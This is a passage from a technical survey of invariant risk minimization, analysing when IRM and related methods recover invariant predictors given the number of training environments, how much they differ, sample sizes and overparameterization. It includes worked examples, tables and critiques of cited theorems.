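The Gaussian counterexamples work because the spurious features add information about the label. In many classification tasks they add none because the invariant features completely determine the label, as when people label photographs by the animal and ignore the background. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* shows that linear classification can also fail in these tasks, for a reason unrelated to d_s.

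In its simplest example, the invariant feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals it. The spurious feature is also 0 or 1 and equals the invariant feature with a probability above one half that varies between environments. A classifier with weight 1 on the invariant feature, weight 0.9 on the spurious one and a threshold of 0.95 is right on all four possible inputs, so its error is zero in every training environment. No classifier can do better, so this one satisfies the IRM constraint when the loss is the error rate. Even infinitely many environments of this kind would not exclude it. Yet if the spurious feature takes the value −5 in a new environment, the classifier gives an example with label 1 a score of 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 and misclassifies it.

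Under the paper's assumptions, whether ERM and IRM succeed depends on the support of the features, which is the set of values they can take. If the test data contain only combinations of invariant and spurious features that also occur in training, both methods succeed, even with a classifier that uses spurious features. If the spurious features can take new values, both fail.

New values of the invariant features are a worse problem, because no method can then guarantee correct predictions. Suppose the training data have two invariant features and every point lies within half a unit of (2, 0) or (−2, 0), with positive labels on the right. The true boundary may be the vertical axis, but a slightly tilted line separates the data equally well. Predicting positive when the first feature exceeds 0 gives the same labels on all the training data as predicting positive when it exceeds 0.2 times the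 second feature, but the two rules disagree at (0.5, 5). Theorem 2 of the paper generalizes this example, showing that if the invariant features in training are bounded and stay a positive distance from the true boundary, every deterministic algorithm fails in some environment that the model allows.

Additional environments help in this setting only if they bring new feature values, especially near the boundary, no matter how many there are. Linear regression does not have this problem because a linear relation learned on a bounded region determines the predictions everywhere, while a classification label shows only which side of the boundary a point is on. The linear-Gaussian classification model also avoids it because Gaussian features can take any value.

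The paper proposes choosing the feasible predictor whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much the output varies, reasoning that a predictor that also responds to the spurious feature produces a more variable output. This works when the invariant features keep the same support and the spurious features are a linear function of them plus bounded noise, but it cannot overcome Theorem 2.

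A nonlinear featurizer can also nearly satisfy the IRMv1 objective while still using spurious features. Theorem 6.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues constructs one that outputs only z_c when the spurious features are near one of the training means, and all the features otherwise. When d_s is large, almost all the training data fall in the first region, so the IRMv1 penalty is exponentially small in d_s. In a test environment far from the training ones, almost all the data fall in the second region, and the predictor behaves like ERM. More training environments would help only by covering the space of possible environments, and in that case we would expect ERM to do well too.

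Apart from Theorem 2, these results limit particular objectives, not every possible algorithm. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses the same linear-Gaussian model and exploits the assumption that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. Its approach needs d_s + 1 environments if it uses only the means of the inputs given the label, but just two with different spurious variances if it also uses the covariances.

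## Quantitative analysis: environments that are nearly collinear or nearly identical

Environments drawn at random satisfy the conditions of the sufficiency theorems "almost surely", but they can still be so close to degenerate that IRMv1, which allows small violations of the constraint, behaves much as it would with degenerate ones. In practice, the important factor is how much the environments differ. The calculations below assume unlimited data in each environment, so they involve no sampling noise.

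### How much a spurious coefficient must vary

Take the linear-Gaussian classification model with all spurious variances equal to 1. A blend p·z_e, with weights p of length 1, has the best coefficient 2p·μ_e in environment e. Let D be the matrix whose rows are the differences μ_e − μ_1, one row for each environment after the first. Its smallest singular value, s_min(D), is the shortest length that Dp can have when p has length 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not give the following bound, but it follows from their model in three steps:

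1. The entries of 2Dp are the differences between the blend's coefficient in each later environment and its coefficient in the first one.
2. The vector 2Dp has a length of at least 2·s_min(D).
3. It has E − 1 entries, so their root mean square is at least 2·s_min(D)/√(E − 1), and at least one entry is that large.

The coefficient of every spurious direction therefore varies by at least this much. For the direction that D shortens most, the root mean square equals the bound, so a learner that tolerates more variation may keep that direction. The theorems require only that s_min(D) is nonzero.

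Random environments show how little that requirement achieves. If there are 100 spurious dimensions and the means have independent standard normal entries, standard approximations for random matrices give the bound for different numbers of environments.

| Environments E | Variation of the least variable direction, 2·s_min(D)/√(E − 1) |
|---|---|
| 101 | 0.01 |
| 151 | 0.37 |
| 201 | 0.59 |
| 401 | 1.0 |

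With 101 environments, the fewest that can suffice, the coefficient of one direction varies by only 0.01, whereas the coefficient of an arbitrary direction typically differs by about 2.8 between the first environment and the others. The average coefficient in the first of these directions has a magnitude of around 0.2 if the means are independent, and around 2 if they share a component with standard normal entries. In the second case, the 101st environment excludes a strong spurious feature only if the learner enforces the constraint to within about 0.01. Adding fifty environments raises the smallest variation in any direction more than thirtyfold. The minimum of d_s + 1 environments is therefore fragile, while 1.5 or 2 times d_s leaves a margin, provided the environments vary by similar amounts in every direction.

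### A third environment that almost agrees with the other two

The same problem appears in the earlier example with spurious means (2, 0) and (0, 2), where two environments leave the spurious feature f = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 feasible. If a third environment has mean (1 + δ, 1 + δ), where δ is a small positive number, the best coefficients on f in the three environments are 2.83, 2.83 and 2.83(1 + δ). Three environments are enough for two spurious dimensions when the variances are equal, so the exact IRM constraint excludes f for any nonzero δ, but s_min(D) is only about 1.26δ.

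The spurious solution 2z_c + 2z₁ + 2z₂ outputs log-odds that, for a positive case, have mean 6 and variance 12 in the first two environments. The slope of the logistic loss with respect to the scale of the predictions is zero there because the variance is twice the mean. In the third environment the mean is 6 + 4δ and the variance is still 12, so the slope is about −0.092δ and the IRMv1 penalty, which is the slope squared, is about 0.0084δ². The spurious solution has a logistic loss of about 0.107 in each environment, compared with 0.356 for the invariant predictor, so it has the lower IRMv1 objective whenever the penalty weight λ is below roughly 88/δ².

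| δ | Coefficient on f in the third environment | Penalty of the spurious solution | λ below which it beats the invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 14,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.86 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 920,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.83 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 89 million |

Halving the difference between the environments quadruples the required λ. Above these values, the minimum moves towards the invariant predictor without reaching it. When λδ² is large, the remaining weight on each spurious feature is about 14/(λδ²), so at δ = 0.1, reducing the weight to 0.01 requires a λ of about 140,000.

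*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) gives another reason why the penalty can be small. Its Theorem 3.1 bounds the squared slope in every environment by 2L times the total training loss, where L is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss for the given featurizer. The bound holds because the loss cannot be negative, and a steep slope where the loss is near zero would take it below zero unless the curve bent sharply. If the environments are so similar that one spurious featurizer reaches a very low loss in all of them, that featurizer passes a slightly relaxed constraint.

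The theorem gives a useful bound only when the training loss is close to zero, as it can be for a very large network that fits its training data almost perfectly. In the example above, L is at most 12 and the total loss is about 0.32, so the bound on the squared slope is 7.7, while the actual value at δ = 0.01 is below one millionth. Noisy labels keep the loss away from zero, so in that case a small slope has to be explained directly by the similarity of the environments.

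Yoshida and Slavakis propose to compensate for limited diversity by extrapolation. They compute a penalty for each environment and choose the weights that maximize the weighted sum of these penalties, where the weights must add up to 1 but may be negative. With three environments, the weights might be 3, −1 and −1. This magnifies differences between the environments' penalties but can't create them where none exist. At δ = 0, the spurious solution has the same penalty in all three environments, so every such weighted sum equals that penalty.

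### Nearly coincident and nearly proportional means

The word "collinear" covers two situations with opposite consequences. Suppose all variances are 1 and there is one invariant feature of strength 1. For small δ > 0, one pair of environments has spurious means (1, 0) and (1, δ), and another pair has (1, 0) and (2, δ). In both pairs the means are almost linearly dependent, and the 2 × 2 matrix of means has determinant δ. As in the affine-hull construction, the strength of the spurious solution is the distance from the origin to the line through the two means. This distance is 1 for the first pair and δ/√(1 + δ²), or about δ, for the second.

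| For δ = 0.1 | Means (1, 0) and (1, δ) | Means (1, 0) and (2, δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the spurious feature | 1 | 0.0995 |
| Training error of the spurious solution | 7.9% | 15.7% |
| Its error if the spurious mean becomes (−1, 0) | 50% | 16.2% |
| Error of the invariant predictor | 15.9% | 15.9% |

When the means nearly coincide, the second environment is close to a copy of the first. z₁ has the same relation to the label in both, so the data give no reason to exclude it. When the means are nearly proportional but differ in length, the best coefficient on z₁ is 2 in one environment and 4 in the other, so the constraint excludes z₁. The constraint still allows a blend made up mostly of z₂, which barely predicts the label in either environment. The blend's weight is only about 2δ, so z₂ would have to shift by about 1/δ in a new environment to cancel the contribution of the invariant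 feature.

Two hospitals where a scanner artefact has the same correlation with the disease are therefore a much worse pair of training environments than two where the same artefact is twice as predictive in one as in the other. If the variances differ, the comparison applies to the rescaled means μ_e/σ_e².

A near coincidence between environments does damage when a direction's average coefficient is large compared with its variation. If the coefficient is 0 in one environment and 2δ in the other, with δ small, the average and the variation are both tiny, and keeping the direction does little harm.

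### A critical penalty for linear regression

This ratio of average to variation appears in a published theorem about regression. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, analyse an estimator that minimizes the average squared error plus γ times an invariance penalty. The penalty looks at each input variable that has a nonzero coefficient and adds up, over the environments, the squared average of that variable times the prediction error. Their Theorem 4.2 guarantees that the correct coefficient vector is the unique minimum, with unlimited data, if γ exceeds a critical value γ*. Up to a factor for how close the inputs are to collinear, γ* is the largest value, over all sets of variables that include a spurious one, of

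(squared average bias) / (variance of the regression coefficients between environments)

The numerator measures how far pooled least squares would be from the truth, and the denominator measures how much the environments differ. For the coefficients of f in the classification example, the squared average divided by the variance is about 4.5/δ², which grows at the same rate as the λ that IRMv1 needs.

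Fan and colleagues illustrate γ* with cows and camels. If 90% of the animals stand on their usual background in one environment and 60% in the other, γ* is reasonable. It is also moderate for 51% and 53%, because the background is then almost useless and dropping it hardly worsens prediction. For 90% and 89% it is much larger. Their Example 4.1 can be used to estimate roughly how much larger. It has one spurious variable, equal to s times the label plus noise, and γ* is proportional to the square of (s₁ + s₂)/(s₂ − s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the values of s in the two environments. Using the correlation between background and animal in place of s, the square is 2.8 for 90% and 60%, 4 for 51% and 53%, and about 6,200 for 90% and 89%.

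Unlike IRMv1, this method excludes the spurious variable completely at a finite penalty, because the penalty on a variable applies in full as soon as its coefficient differs from zero. A spurious variable with a coefficient of 0.0001 is still almost as correlated with the prediction error as it would be with a coefficient of zero, and the objective penalizes all of that correlation. However, the objective is no longer smooth, and minimizing it exactly requires searching over sets of variables.

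The method can also succeed with only two environments, however many spurious variables there are, but it needs unmixed inputs, meaning that each variable is either important or not. In the example with means (2, 0) and (0, 2), the best coefficients on z₁ and z₂ are (4, 0) in one environment and (0, 4) in the other, so any set that contains a spurious variable fails the comparison. If the learner instead receives the rotated variables (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2, the first has the same coefficient in both environments and passes. IRM allows arbitrary mixtures, so it has to rule out a continuum of them, while a method that selects variables has to rule out only a finite number of sets.

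In Example 4.1, two environments can differ greatly and still fail to exclude a spurious variable. Let the invariant variable x₁ have variance ½, let y be x₁ plus noise of variance ½, and let x₂ be s·y plus noise of variance 1. The best coefficient on x₂ alone is s/(s² + 1). This is 0.4 for both s = 2 and s = ½, so x₂ passes the invariance test. Its mean squared error is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. The average is 0.5, the same as for x₁, so the average loss doesn't distinguish the two variables either. Fan and colleagues' condition that s₁s₂ must differ from 1 excludes this pair of environments. A pair with s = 2 and s = 0.51 barely satisfies the condition, and γ* is then very large even though the environments differ greatly.

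### Approximate invariance divided by small differences

Arjovsky and colleagues expect IRM to tolerate mild misspecification because it depends smoothly on the second moments of the data. They contrast it with causal discovery methods that apply a threshold to a statistical test, where a slight violation can flip the outcome.

The argument is right about the objective but leaves out how fast the solution moves. In the three-environment example, suppose that the invariant feature is not quite invariant: its mean is 1 in the first two environments and 1 + η in the third. Write a predictor as a·z_c + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂. It is feasible if the variance of its output is twice the mean in every environment. Subtracting the equations from each other leaves b₁ = b₂ and

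b₁/a = −η/(2δ)

The error in the solution is the size of the violation divided by the difference between the environments. For a fixed δ, the error shrinks to zero with η, as Arjovsky and colleagues expect, but the constant multiplying η is 1/(2δ). The results for δ = 0.01 are as follows.

| Mean of z_c in the third environment | IRM solution | Error if the spurious mean becomes (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
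| 1 | 2z_c | 15.9% |
| 0.999 | 2.19z_c + 0.11(z₁ + z₂) | 18.5% |
| 0.99 | 2.67z_c + 1.33(z₁ + z₂) | 50% |
| 1.01 | only the zero predictor is feasible | 50% |

Changing one mean by 1% makes the method switch from the correct predictor to one that relies heavily on the spurious features. If the mean changes by 1% in the other direction, the only feasible predictor is one that ignores the input.

A softer penalty does not solve the problem, because the invariant predictor now has a penalty of about 0.071η² in the third environment. If η is above about 0.42δ or below about −0.29δ, the invariant predictor has both a higher loss and a higher penalty than the spurious solution, so no λ makes it preferable. "Mild misspecification" must therefore mean misspecification that is small relative to the differences between the environments. If those differences are of order one, the smoothness claim is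 reasonable.

The same division occurs openly in an older estimator. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, consider linear systems in which environments differ because something adds extra variation to the inputs, but not to the label directly. Hidden variables may affect both the inputs and the label. The average of each input times the noise in the label then need not be zero, but it is the same in every environment, a property they call inner-product invariance. Subtracting one environment from the other removes it and leaves a linear system

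Gβ = Z

where G is the difference between the second-moment matrices of the inputs in the two environments and Z is the difference between the averages of input times label. If G is invertible, the coefficients are β = G⁻¹Z. With a single input this is one difference divided by another.

Two environments can be enough for any number of inputs. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that one environment has no interventions and that the interventions are not degenerate on the variables they affect. They prove that the coefficients are then identifiable exactly when every input receives an intervention in some environment, so the number of environments matters only indirectly.

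If inner-product invariance fails slightly and the averages differ between the environments by a vector η, the error in β is G⁻¹η, which can be as long as ‖η‖/s_min(G). One of their examples has three inputs, a single nonzero true coefficient equal to 1, and noise variances of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. If the second variance is changed to 1 + h, G is proportional to h and its smallest singular value is 0.17h. A violation of length 0.01 can then shift the coefficients by up to 0.02 at h = 3 and up to 2 at h = 0.03.

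For the version of the method that penalizes large coefficients, their Lemma 1 gives a bound of the same form. Its denominator is what they call the causal cone invertibility factor, roughly the smallest factor by which G can scale an error concentrated on the relevant variables. The lemma is purely algebraic, so it covers errors from a wrong model as well as errors from limited data, the usual concern with weak interventions.

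Combining environments can also remove the differences between them. Pooling several environments into two groups preserves inner-product invariance, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that the effects of several strong interventions may average out. They recommend pooling when the groups are homogeneous and keeping environments separate when the interventions are strong and different.

Real features may not be exactly invariant. Zhong, Pan and Lei (2024), in *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features*, model every feature's coefficient as varying across environments. The coefficients of content features vary little around a stable value, while those of environmental features vary more and average zero. Under this model, an invariance constraint should tolerate some variation, because an exact one would discard useful features. Similar environments also become harder to interpret,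 since a small variation in training may come from a nearly stable feature or from an unstable one whose coefficient changes little across these environments.

### A graded result for domain-adjusted regression

The theorems for IRM with unlimited data give no guarantee if the learner has even one environment fewer than a threshold number. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) argue against this that improvement should be gradual if the environments do not vary too much, and prove a bound of that kind for a different objective, DARE.

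DARE adjusts the features of each environment instead of looking for features with a constant coefficient. It assumes that all environments share hidden variables ε and a fixed rule for the label, and that each environment shifts ε by its own mean b_e and transforms it by its own matrix A_e to produce the observed features. The method first rescales each environment's features so that their covariance becomes the identity matrix, which undoes the transformation. It then fits one linear predictor to the adjusted features of all environments, constrained so that the environment means have no effect on the prediction. The solution is the true coefficient vector β* with its component in the span of the environment means removed. The covariance of a new environment is unknown, so the method uses a guess for the adjustment, such as the average from training.

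Theorem 5.9 assumes that the means b_e are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ_b, that Σ_b covers exactly the directions outside an invariant subspace, and that the test environment is fixed. It has two parts:

1. If E is at least the rank of Σ_b, DARE recovers the best worst-case predictor exactly, with probability one.
2. If E is smaller than the rank but at least the effective rank r(Σ_b), then with high probability the excess risk is at most of order (‖Σ_b‖/ξ)·√(r(Σ_b)/E), plus a term for the confidence level that also falls with E.

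The rank of Σ_b replaces d_s, so DARE needs one fewer environment than IRM with equal variances. IRM needs the extra environment to determine the shared number t in its equations, which DARE fixes at zero.

The effective rank is the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ_b divided by the largest eigenvalue, ‖Σ_b‖. If environments differ mainly in a few directions, the effective rank is small even when the rank is large. For example, if Σ_b has ten nonzero eigenvalues 1, ½, ¼ and so on, its rank is 10 but its effective rank is about 2. Intuitively, a handful of environments is enough to reveal the few directions that matter. The bound on the gap between the risk and its optimum then shrinks like 1/√E, so four times as many environments halve it.

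The remaining factor, ξ, is the smallest gap between consecutive eigenvalues of Σ_b, and it weakens the result considerably. By this definition, ξ is zero and the bound is infinite whenever the invariant subspace has two or more dimensions, because Σ_b then has several eigenvalues equal to zero. If the zero is counted only once, the bound is finite but never small. Let k be the rank of Σ_b. The k gaps, including the one between the smallest nonzero eigenvalue and zero, add up to the largest eigenvalue, so the smallest gap is at most 1/k of it and ‖Σ_b‖/ξ is at least k. The second part applies only when E is below k, where √(r(Σ_b)/E) is larger than 1/√k. The product of these two factors therefore always exceeds √k, before the unstated constant is included.

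Rapid eigenvalue decay makes the effective rank small, but it also makes the gaps between eigenvalues small, which loosens the bound. For the ten halving eigenvalues, the smallest gap is 1/512, so with nine environments the bound is at least 512 × √(2/9), or about 241, times the constant. The second part is therefore weak as a guarantee. It is more useful as a proposal to measure how the variation between environments spreads over directions, instead of only counting the directions.

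Neither part transfers to IRM, which has no step that adjusts each environment separately. DARE also assumes that the matrices A_e share the same right singular vectors, so that the adjustment recovers the hidden variables. Its worst-case guarantee covers only test environments with limited variation in new directions, but it allows any bounded shift in directions where the training means already vary. The closest IRM result to a graded one is in the Gaussian model, where the strength of the spurious solution falls gradually with E when the means are independent.

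### Distances between whole distributions

Singular values and coefficient variances depend on the model. A simpler proposal is to measure how far apart the training distributions are. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) do this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart from data. They conclude that a large shift between training environments brings any estimator, including ERM, closer to an invariant predictor.

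Their Theorem 1 assumes that no two environments have a KL divergence above α and that E is at least 2e^α + 1. It then bounds the share of environments in which a predictor is far from the correct labelling rule by

1 − (α + log 2)/log(E − 1) + √(log(1/δ)/(2E))

where δ is here the probability that the bound fails. A larger α gives a smaller bound, and Zheng and Teng conclude that shift helps.

The theorem cannot hold as Zheng and Teng state it. Because α is only an upper limit on the divergences, environments that barely differ also satisfy the assumption for a large α. With 1,001 environments, α can be log 500, about 6.2. The bound then implies, with 95% confidence, that the predictor is far from correct in at most about 4% of environments. But the bound applies to any predictor in the class, including one that ignores the data and gets every label wrong. The first part of the formula has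 the form of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, where it is a lower limit on the error of the best estimator. If that limit falls as the environments move apart, good estimation becomes possible, but no particular method is guaranteed to achieve it. Zheng and Teng list as limitations that the theorem ignores the sample size and the complexity of the hypothesis class.

Their regression example has a different explanation from the one they offer. The label is a multiple of an invariant variable plus noise of variance b, and the spurious variable is the label plus noise of variance c. Pooled least squares puts a weight of b/(b + c) on the spurious variable, with c averaged over the environments. One of their datasets has b = 1 and c = 1, 2 and 3, which gives a weight of 0.33. The other has c = 1, 2, 3, ..., 30, which gives 0.06. Thirty identical environments with c =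 15.5 would also give 0.06, with no shift between them, so the improvement comes from a noisier spurious variable. If one of two environments with c = 1 changes to c = 0.01, the shift increases but the weight on the spurious variable rises from 0.50 to 0.66.

For methods that compare environments, the direction of the shift matters, but the KL divergence does not measure it. In Fan and colleagues' Example 4.1, the divergence between two environments is ½(s₂ − s₁)². The pair s = 2 and s = ½ has a divergence of 1.125 but leaves the spurious variable as good as the invariant one. The pair s = 0.5 and s = 0.2 has a divergence of 0.045, yet it identifies the invariant variable with a moderate penalty.

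Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, takes the earlier result as showing that a large shift can make up for a small number of domains, and adds a bound on the error in new environments. One part of the bound depends on the number of samples per domain. The rest is a multiple of two average distances between the training and test domains, one for the data and one for the data with the inputs replaced by the best predictions. This part does not shrink with more environments or more data. Larger distances raise the bound because they are between training and test domains, not between training environments. Because the loss has a maximum, the distance term is informative only when the two distances add up to less than about 0.35, though each can be as large as 0.83.

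## Finite samples: how much data each environment must supply

The theorems on the number of environments assume unlimited data from each environment, which determines every mean and covariance exactly. With n examples per environment, an estimated mean is off by about σ/√n in every direction. Identical environments then appear to differ, and their estimated means are in general position with probability one, so a learner cannot check the non-degeneracy conditions from the sample. The invariant features also appear to vary across environments, so the optimal invariant predictor no longer satisfies the constraint exactly.

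### Telling the third environment from the first two

The earlier example has unit variances and spurious means (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1 + δ, 1 + δ). The learner can exclude the spurious feature f only if it can detect that the third mean is not on the line through the first two.

1. The coordinates of every point on the line add up to 2, while those of the third mean add up to 2 + 2δ. The distance from the line is therefore 2δ/√2 = √2·δ.
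2. The third mean lies opposite the midpoint of the first two. The estimated distance is the third estimated mean minus the average of the other two, measured perpendicular to the line. Its variance is 1/n + ¼(1/n + 1/n) = 3/(2n).
3. The distance equals two standard errors when √2·δ = 2√(3/(2n)). Squaring both sides gives 2δ² = 6/n, so n = 3/δ².

The 3/δ² threshold is 300 examples per environment at δ = 0.1 and 30,000 at δ = 0.01. The penalty weight λ that IRMv1 needs in the same example also grows as 1/δ². With 3/δ² examples, the estimated distance exceeds two standard errors only half the time. Raising that to 80% of the time takes about 6/δ² examples.

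Learning a good predictor takes more data than detecting the difference. The estimated mean of the invariant feature is equally noisy, so at n = 3/δ² it typically appears to shift by about 0.7δ between the third environment and the other two. An exact IRM solution compensates by giving each spurious feature a weight of 0.7δ/(2δ), or 35% of the weight on the invariant feature. If the apparent shift is downward, the solution is about 2.7z_c + 1.0(z₁ + z₂), and its error rate is 40% after the spurious mean becomes (−2, 0), compared with 15.9% for the invariant predictor. The solution is the same even if the learner knows the spurious means exactly. Reducing each spurious weight to 5% of the invariant weight takes about 150/δ² examples.

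| δ | Two standard errors, 3/δ² | 80% reliability, 6/δ² | Spurious weight of 5%, 150/δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 600 | 15,000 |
| 0.01 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.001 | 3 million | 6 million | 150 million |

Extra environments can greatly reduce the total data needed when there are many spurious dimensions. With 100 spurious dimensions and random means, the coefficient of the least variable spurious direction varies by only 0.01 across 101 environments, but by 0.37 across 151. With n examples per environment, sampling noise makes the coefficient of an invariant direction vary by about 2√(2/n). The two variations are equal at n = 80,000 with 101 environments and at n = 58 with 151, for totals of about 8 million and 9,000 examples. These estimates are rough because they ignore the learner's search over many directions.

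### The exact constraint on sampled data

Kamath and colleagues point out that applying the exact IRM constraint to samples will very probably leave no invariant predictor. In linear regression with unlimited data, the optimal invariant predictor v* solves every environment's equation because its predictions are uncorrelated with the label noise. In a sample, that correlation is slightly different from zero, so v* solves none of the equations. By the earlier count of equations, d + 1 environments then leave only the zero predictor for almost every sample.

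Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this with the two-bit example. In their three environments, the invariant feature disagrees with the label 25% of the time, and the spurious feature disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Linear IRM finds the invariant predictor. To imitate sampled data, they then change the invariant feature's rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and the spurious feature's to 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2%. Linear IRM now returns the zero predictor. With 7,500 examples, the standard error of the 25% rate is half a percentage point, so this is not an extreme sample.

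IRMv1 is less fragile because it only penalizes violations. At small λ it gives similar predictors for the exact and the perturbed environments, but as λ grows it abruptly switches to the zero predictor on the perturbed ones. A very small λ leaves the spurious feature in, and a very large one enforces constraints perturbed by noise. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ could grow with the sample size at an appropriate rate, which they do not derive. They also propose accepting any classifier whose loss is within ε of the best classifier's loss in each environment, but leave open how to implement this for the full form of IRM.

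### Sample complexity with a relaxed constraint

Ahuja and colleagues analyse a relaxed constraint of this kind for IRMv1. The learner picks the predictor with the lowest average loss among those in a finite set H whose average squared gradient penalty is at most ε. Both averages are estimated from data.

In their first setting, the relation between the label and the whole input is the same in every environment, so there is nothing spurious to exclude. ERM and IRM then both converge to the right predictor and need nearly the same amount of data when H is large. In the second setting, some features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. ERM stays biased there however much data it has. For IRM with a linear model and squared error, their Proposition 5 requires a total number of examples, over all environments, of

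(16·L⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/q)

where L bounds the gradient of the loss on a single example and q is the probability of failure. Every solution then lies within √ε of v*.

If L = 1, q = 0.05, and each of 20 coefficients can take ten values, coming within 0.1 of v* takes about 8 million examples. Halving that distance divides ε by four, which multiplies the data needed by 16, compared with four in ordinary regression. These numbers come from a worst-case bound, and a real problem may need far less data.

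The formula omits the number of environments because the theorem assumes at least 2d of them in the linear case and on the order of d^k for polynomials of degree k.

The assumption also becomes stricter as ε shrinks. This eigenvalue condition, described earlier, requires the squared components of the residual vectors M_e u − b_e, summed over environments, to be at least ¼ in every direction. Whenever there is an invariant feature, some direction is perpendicular to all the vectors b_e. If the inputs are scaled so that no M_e has an eigenvalue above 1, each environment contributes at most ε to the sum in this direction when u has length √ε. The assumption therefore requires at least 1/(4ε) environments, which is 25 for a distance √ε of 0.1 and 2,500 for a distance of 0.01. So the theorem does not show that IRM converges to v* as the data grow in a fixed set of environments.

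The experiments in the same paper use only two training environments. On Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so no predictor based on the digit alone can have an error rate much below 25%.

| Training examples | Test error, ERM | Test error, IRM |
|---|---|---|
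| 1,000 | 78% | 77% |
| 5,000 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 60% |
| 30,000 | 70% | 50% |
| 60,000 | 72% | 33% |

About 100 images per environment are enough to distinguish 90% agreement between colour and label from 80% at two standard errors. IRM needed tens of thousands, presumably because the network also had to learn to recognize digits well enough to rely on them instead of colour. In a variant where a hidden variable influences both colour and label, IRM still had an error of 45% with 60,000 examples, against 68% for ERM. In a variant where the relation between input and label does not shift, ERM had a slightly lower error than IRM, 8.2% against 9.6%.

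### Models that fit the training data perfectly

The constraint stops working altogether when a model has enough parameters to fit every training example. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear regression with two training environments. In its setup, the label is a linear function of d_c invariant features plus noise. Each of the d_s spurious features is the label plus noise whose size depends on the environment, and the remaining d_r features are pure noise.

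If d_c + d_s + d_r exceeds the total number of examples, the regression has enough coefficients to match every label exactly. The loss and its gradient are then zero in each environment, so the IRMv1 objective is zero for any λ. The invariant predictor has a positive loss because of the label noise, so the perfect fit has a lower objective value. If d_s + d_r alone exceeds the number of examples, a perfect fit exists that uses no invariant features.

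Adding environments helps only by adding examples. For instance, 500 environments with 20 examples each supply 10,000 equations, and a predictor with 10,001 features can satisfy all of them, however different the environments are. The result identifies the predictors that minimize the objective, but not the predictor that training finds. On Colored MNIST with 50,000 images, IRMv1 lost only part of its advantage over ERM as the network's width grew from 160 to 640. Its test accuracy fell from 68.5% to 60.2%, while ERM's stayed at about 20 to 23%. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, also conclude that IRM degenerates to ERM when the model overfits.

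Zhou and colleagues propose limiting the number of features throughout training. They prove that if the limit is d_c and the number of examples per environment exceeds a constant plus a multiple of log d, then with high probability the invariant features have the lowest IRMv1 objective of all permitted feature sets. As with Fan and colleagues' method, two environments are enough for any d_s, but only if the inputs are unmixed. In the experiment above, the sparse version reached 73.6% test accuracy at width 640, close to the 74.5% of a network trained on data without the spurious colours. Du and Banerjee's *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* continues this line of work.

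The failure is not specific to IRM. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a result for every learning rule that separates its training data with a positive margin, including rules that know which environment each example came from. Their model has two equally common labels and two environments:

x = y·(μ_c + θ_e μ_s) + Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each of d dimensions

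The vectors μ_c and μ_s are perpendicular and point in random directions. Only the scalar θ_e differs between environments, with θ₁ = 1. Two environments are enough with unlimited data and θ₂ ≠ 1, because the difference between their means gives the direction of μ_s.

Their Theorem 1 takes any sample sizes N₁ and N₂ above 65 and any margin γ up to 1/(4√N), where N = N₁ + N₂. The margin is the smallest distance of a training example from the decision boundary, divided by σ√d. Under a condition on θ₂, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension d > N for which the following holds with high probability:

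1. A simple classifier separates the training data with a margin above 1/(4√N).
2. Every learned classifier with a margin of at least γ has an error rate of at least 50% for some θ between −1 and 1.
3. A two-stage algorithm that does not try to separate the data has an error rate as low as desired for all such θ.

The reason is that a perfect fit and invariance make opposite demands on the weights. Take σ² = 1/d, as in the proof.

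1. The learner has no information about the parts of μ_c and μ_s outside the span of the training examples, so in high dimensions only the part of the classifier inside that span matters. It has the form w = Σ β_i y_i x_i, with one weight β_i per example.
2. The noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular to each other and have length close to 1, while the signals are weak. The margin of example i is therefore roughly β_i, so separating all the examples requires all the β_i to be positive.
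3. The reliance of w on the spurious direction is roughly ‖μ_s‖² times (the sum of the β_i in environment 1 plus θ₂ times the sum in environment 2). Invariance requires this to be zero, which is impossible with positive weights if θ₂ is zero or positive.

If μ_s is sufficiently longer than μ_c, the learned classifier relies more on the spurious direction than on the invariant one, and reversing the correlation raises its error rate to at least 50%. μ_c itself gives an invariant classifier that separates the data, but no learner can reliably pick it out from the other classifiers that fit the data perfectly.

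The condition on θ₂ limits the theorem. If the second environment reverses the correlation, the effects of positive weights in the two environments can cancel. At the largest permitted margin and with equal sample sizes, the theorem covers θ₂ only down to about −0.01. To cover a complete reversal, the first environment would have to be about 4,600 times as large as the second. The theorem is also an existence result, for problems whose dimension is at least of order N² and whose invariant signal is weaker than the spurious signal.

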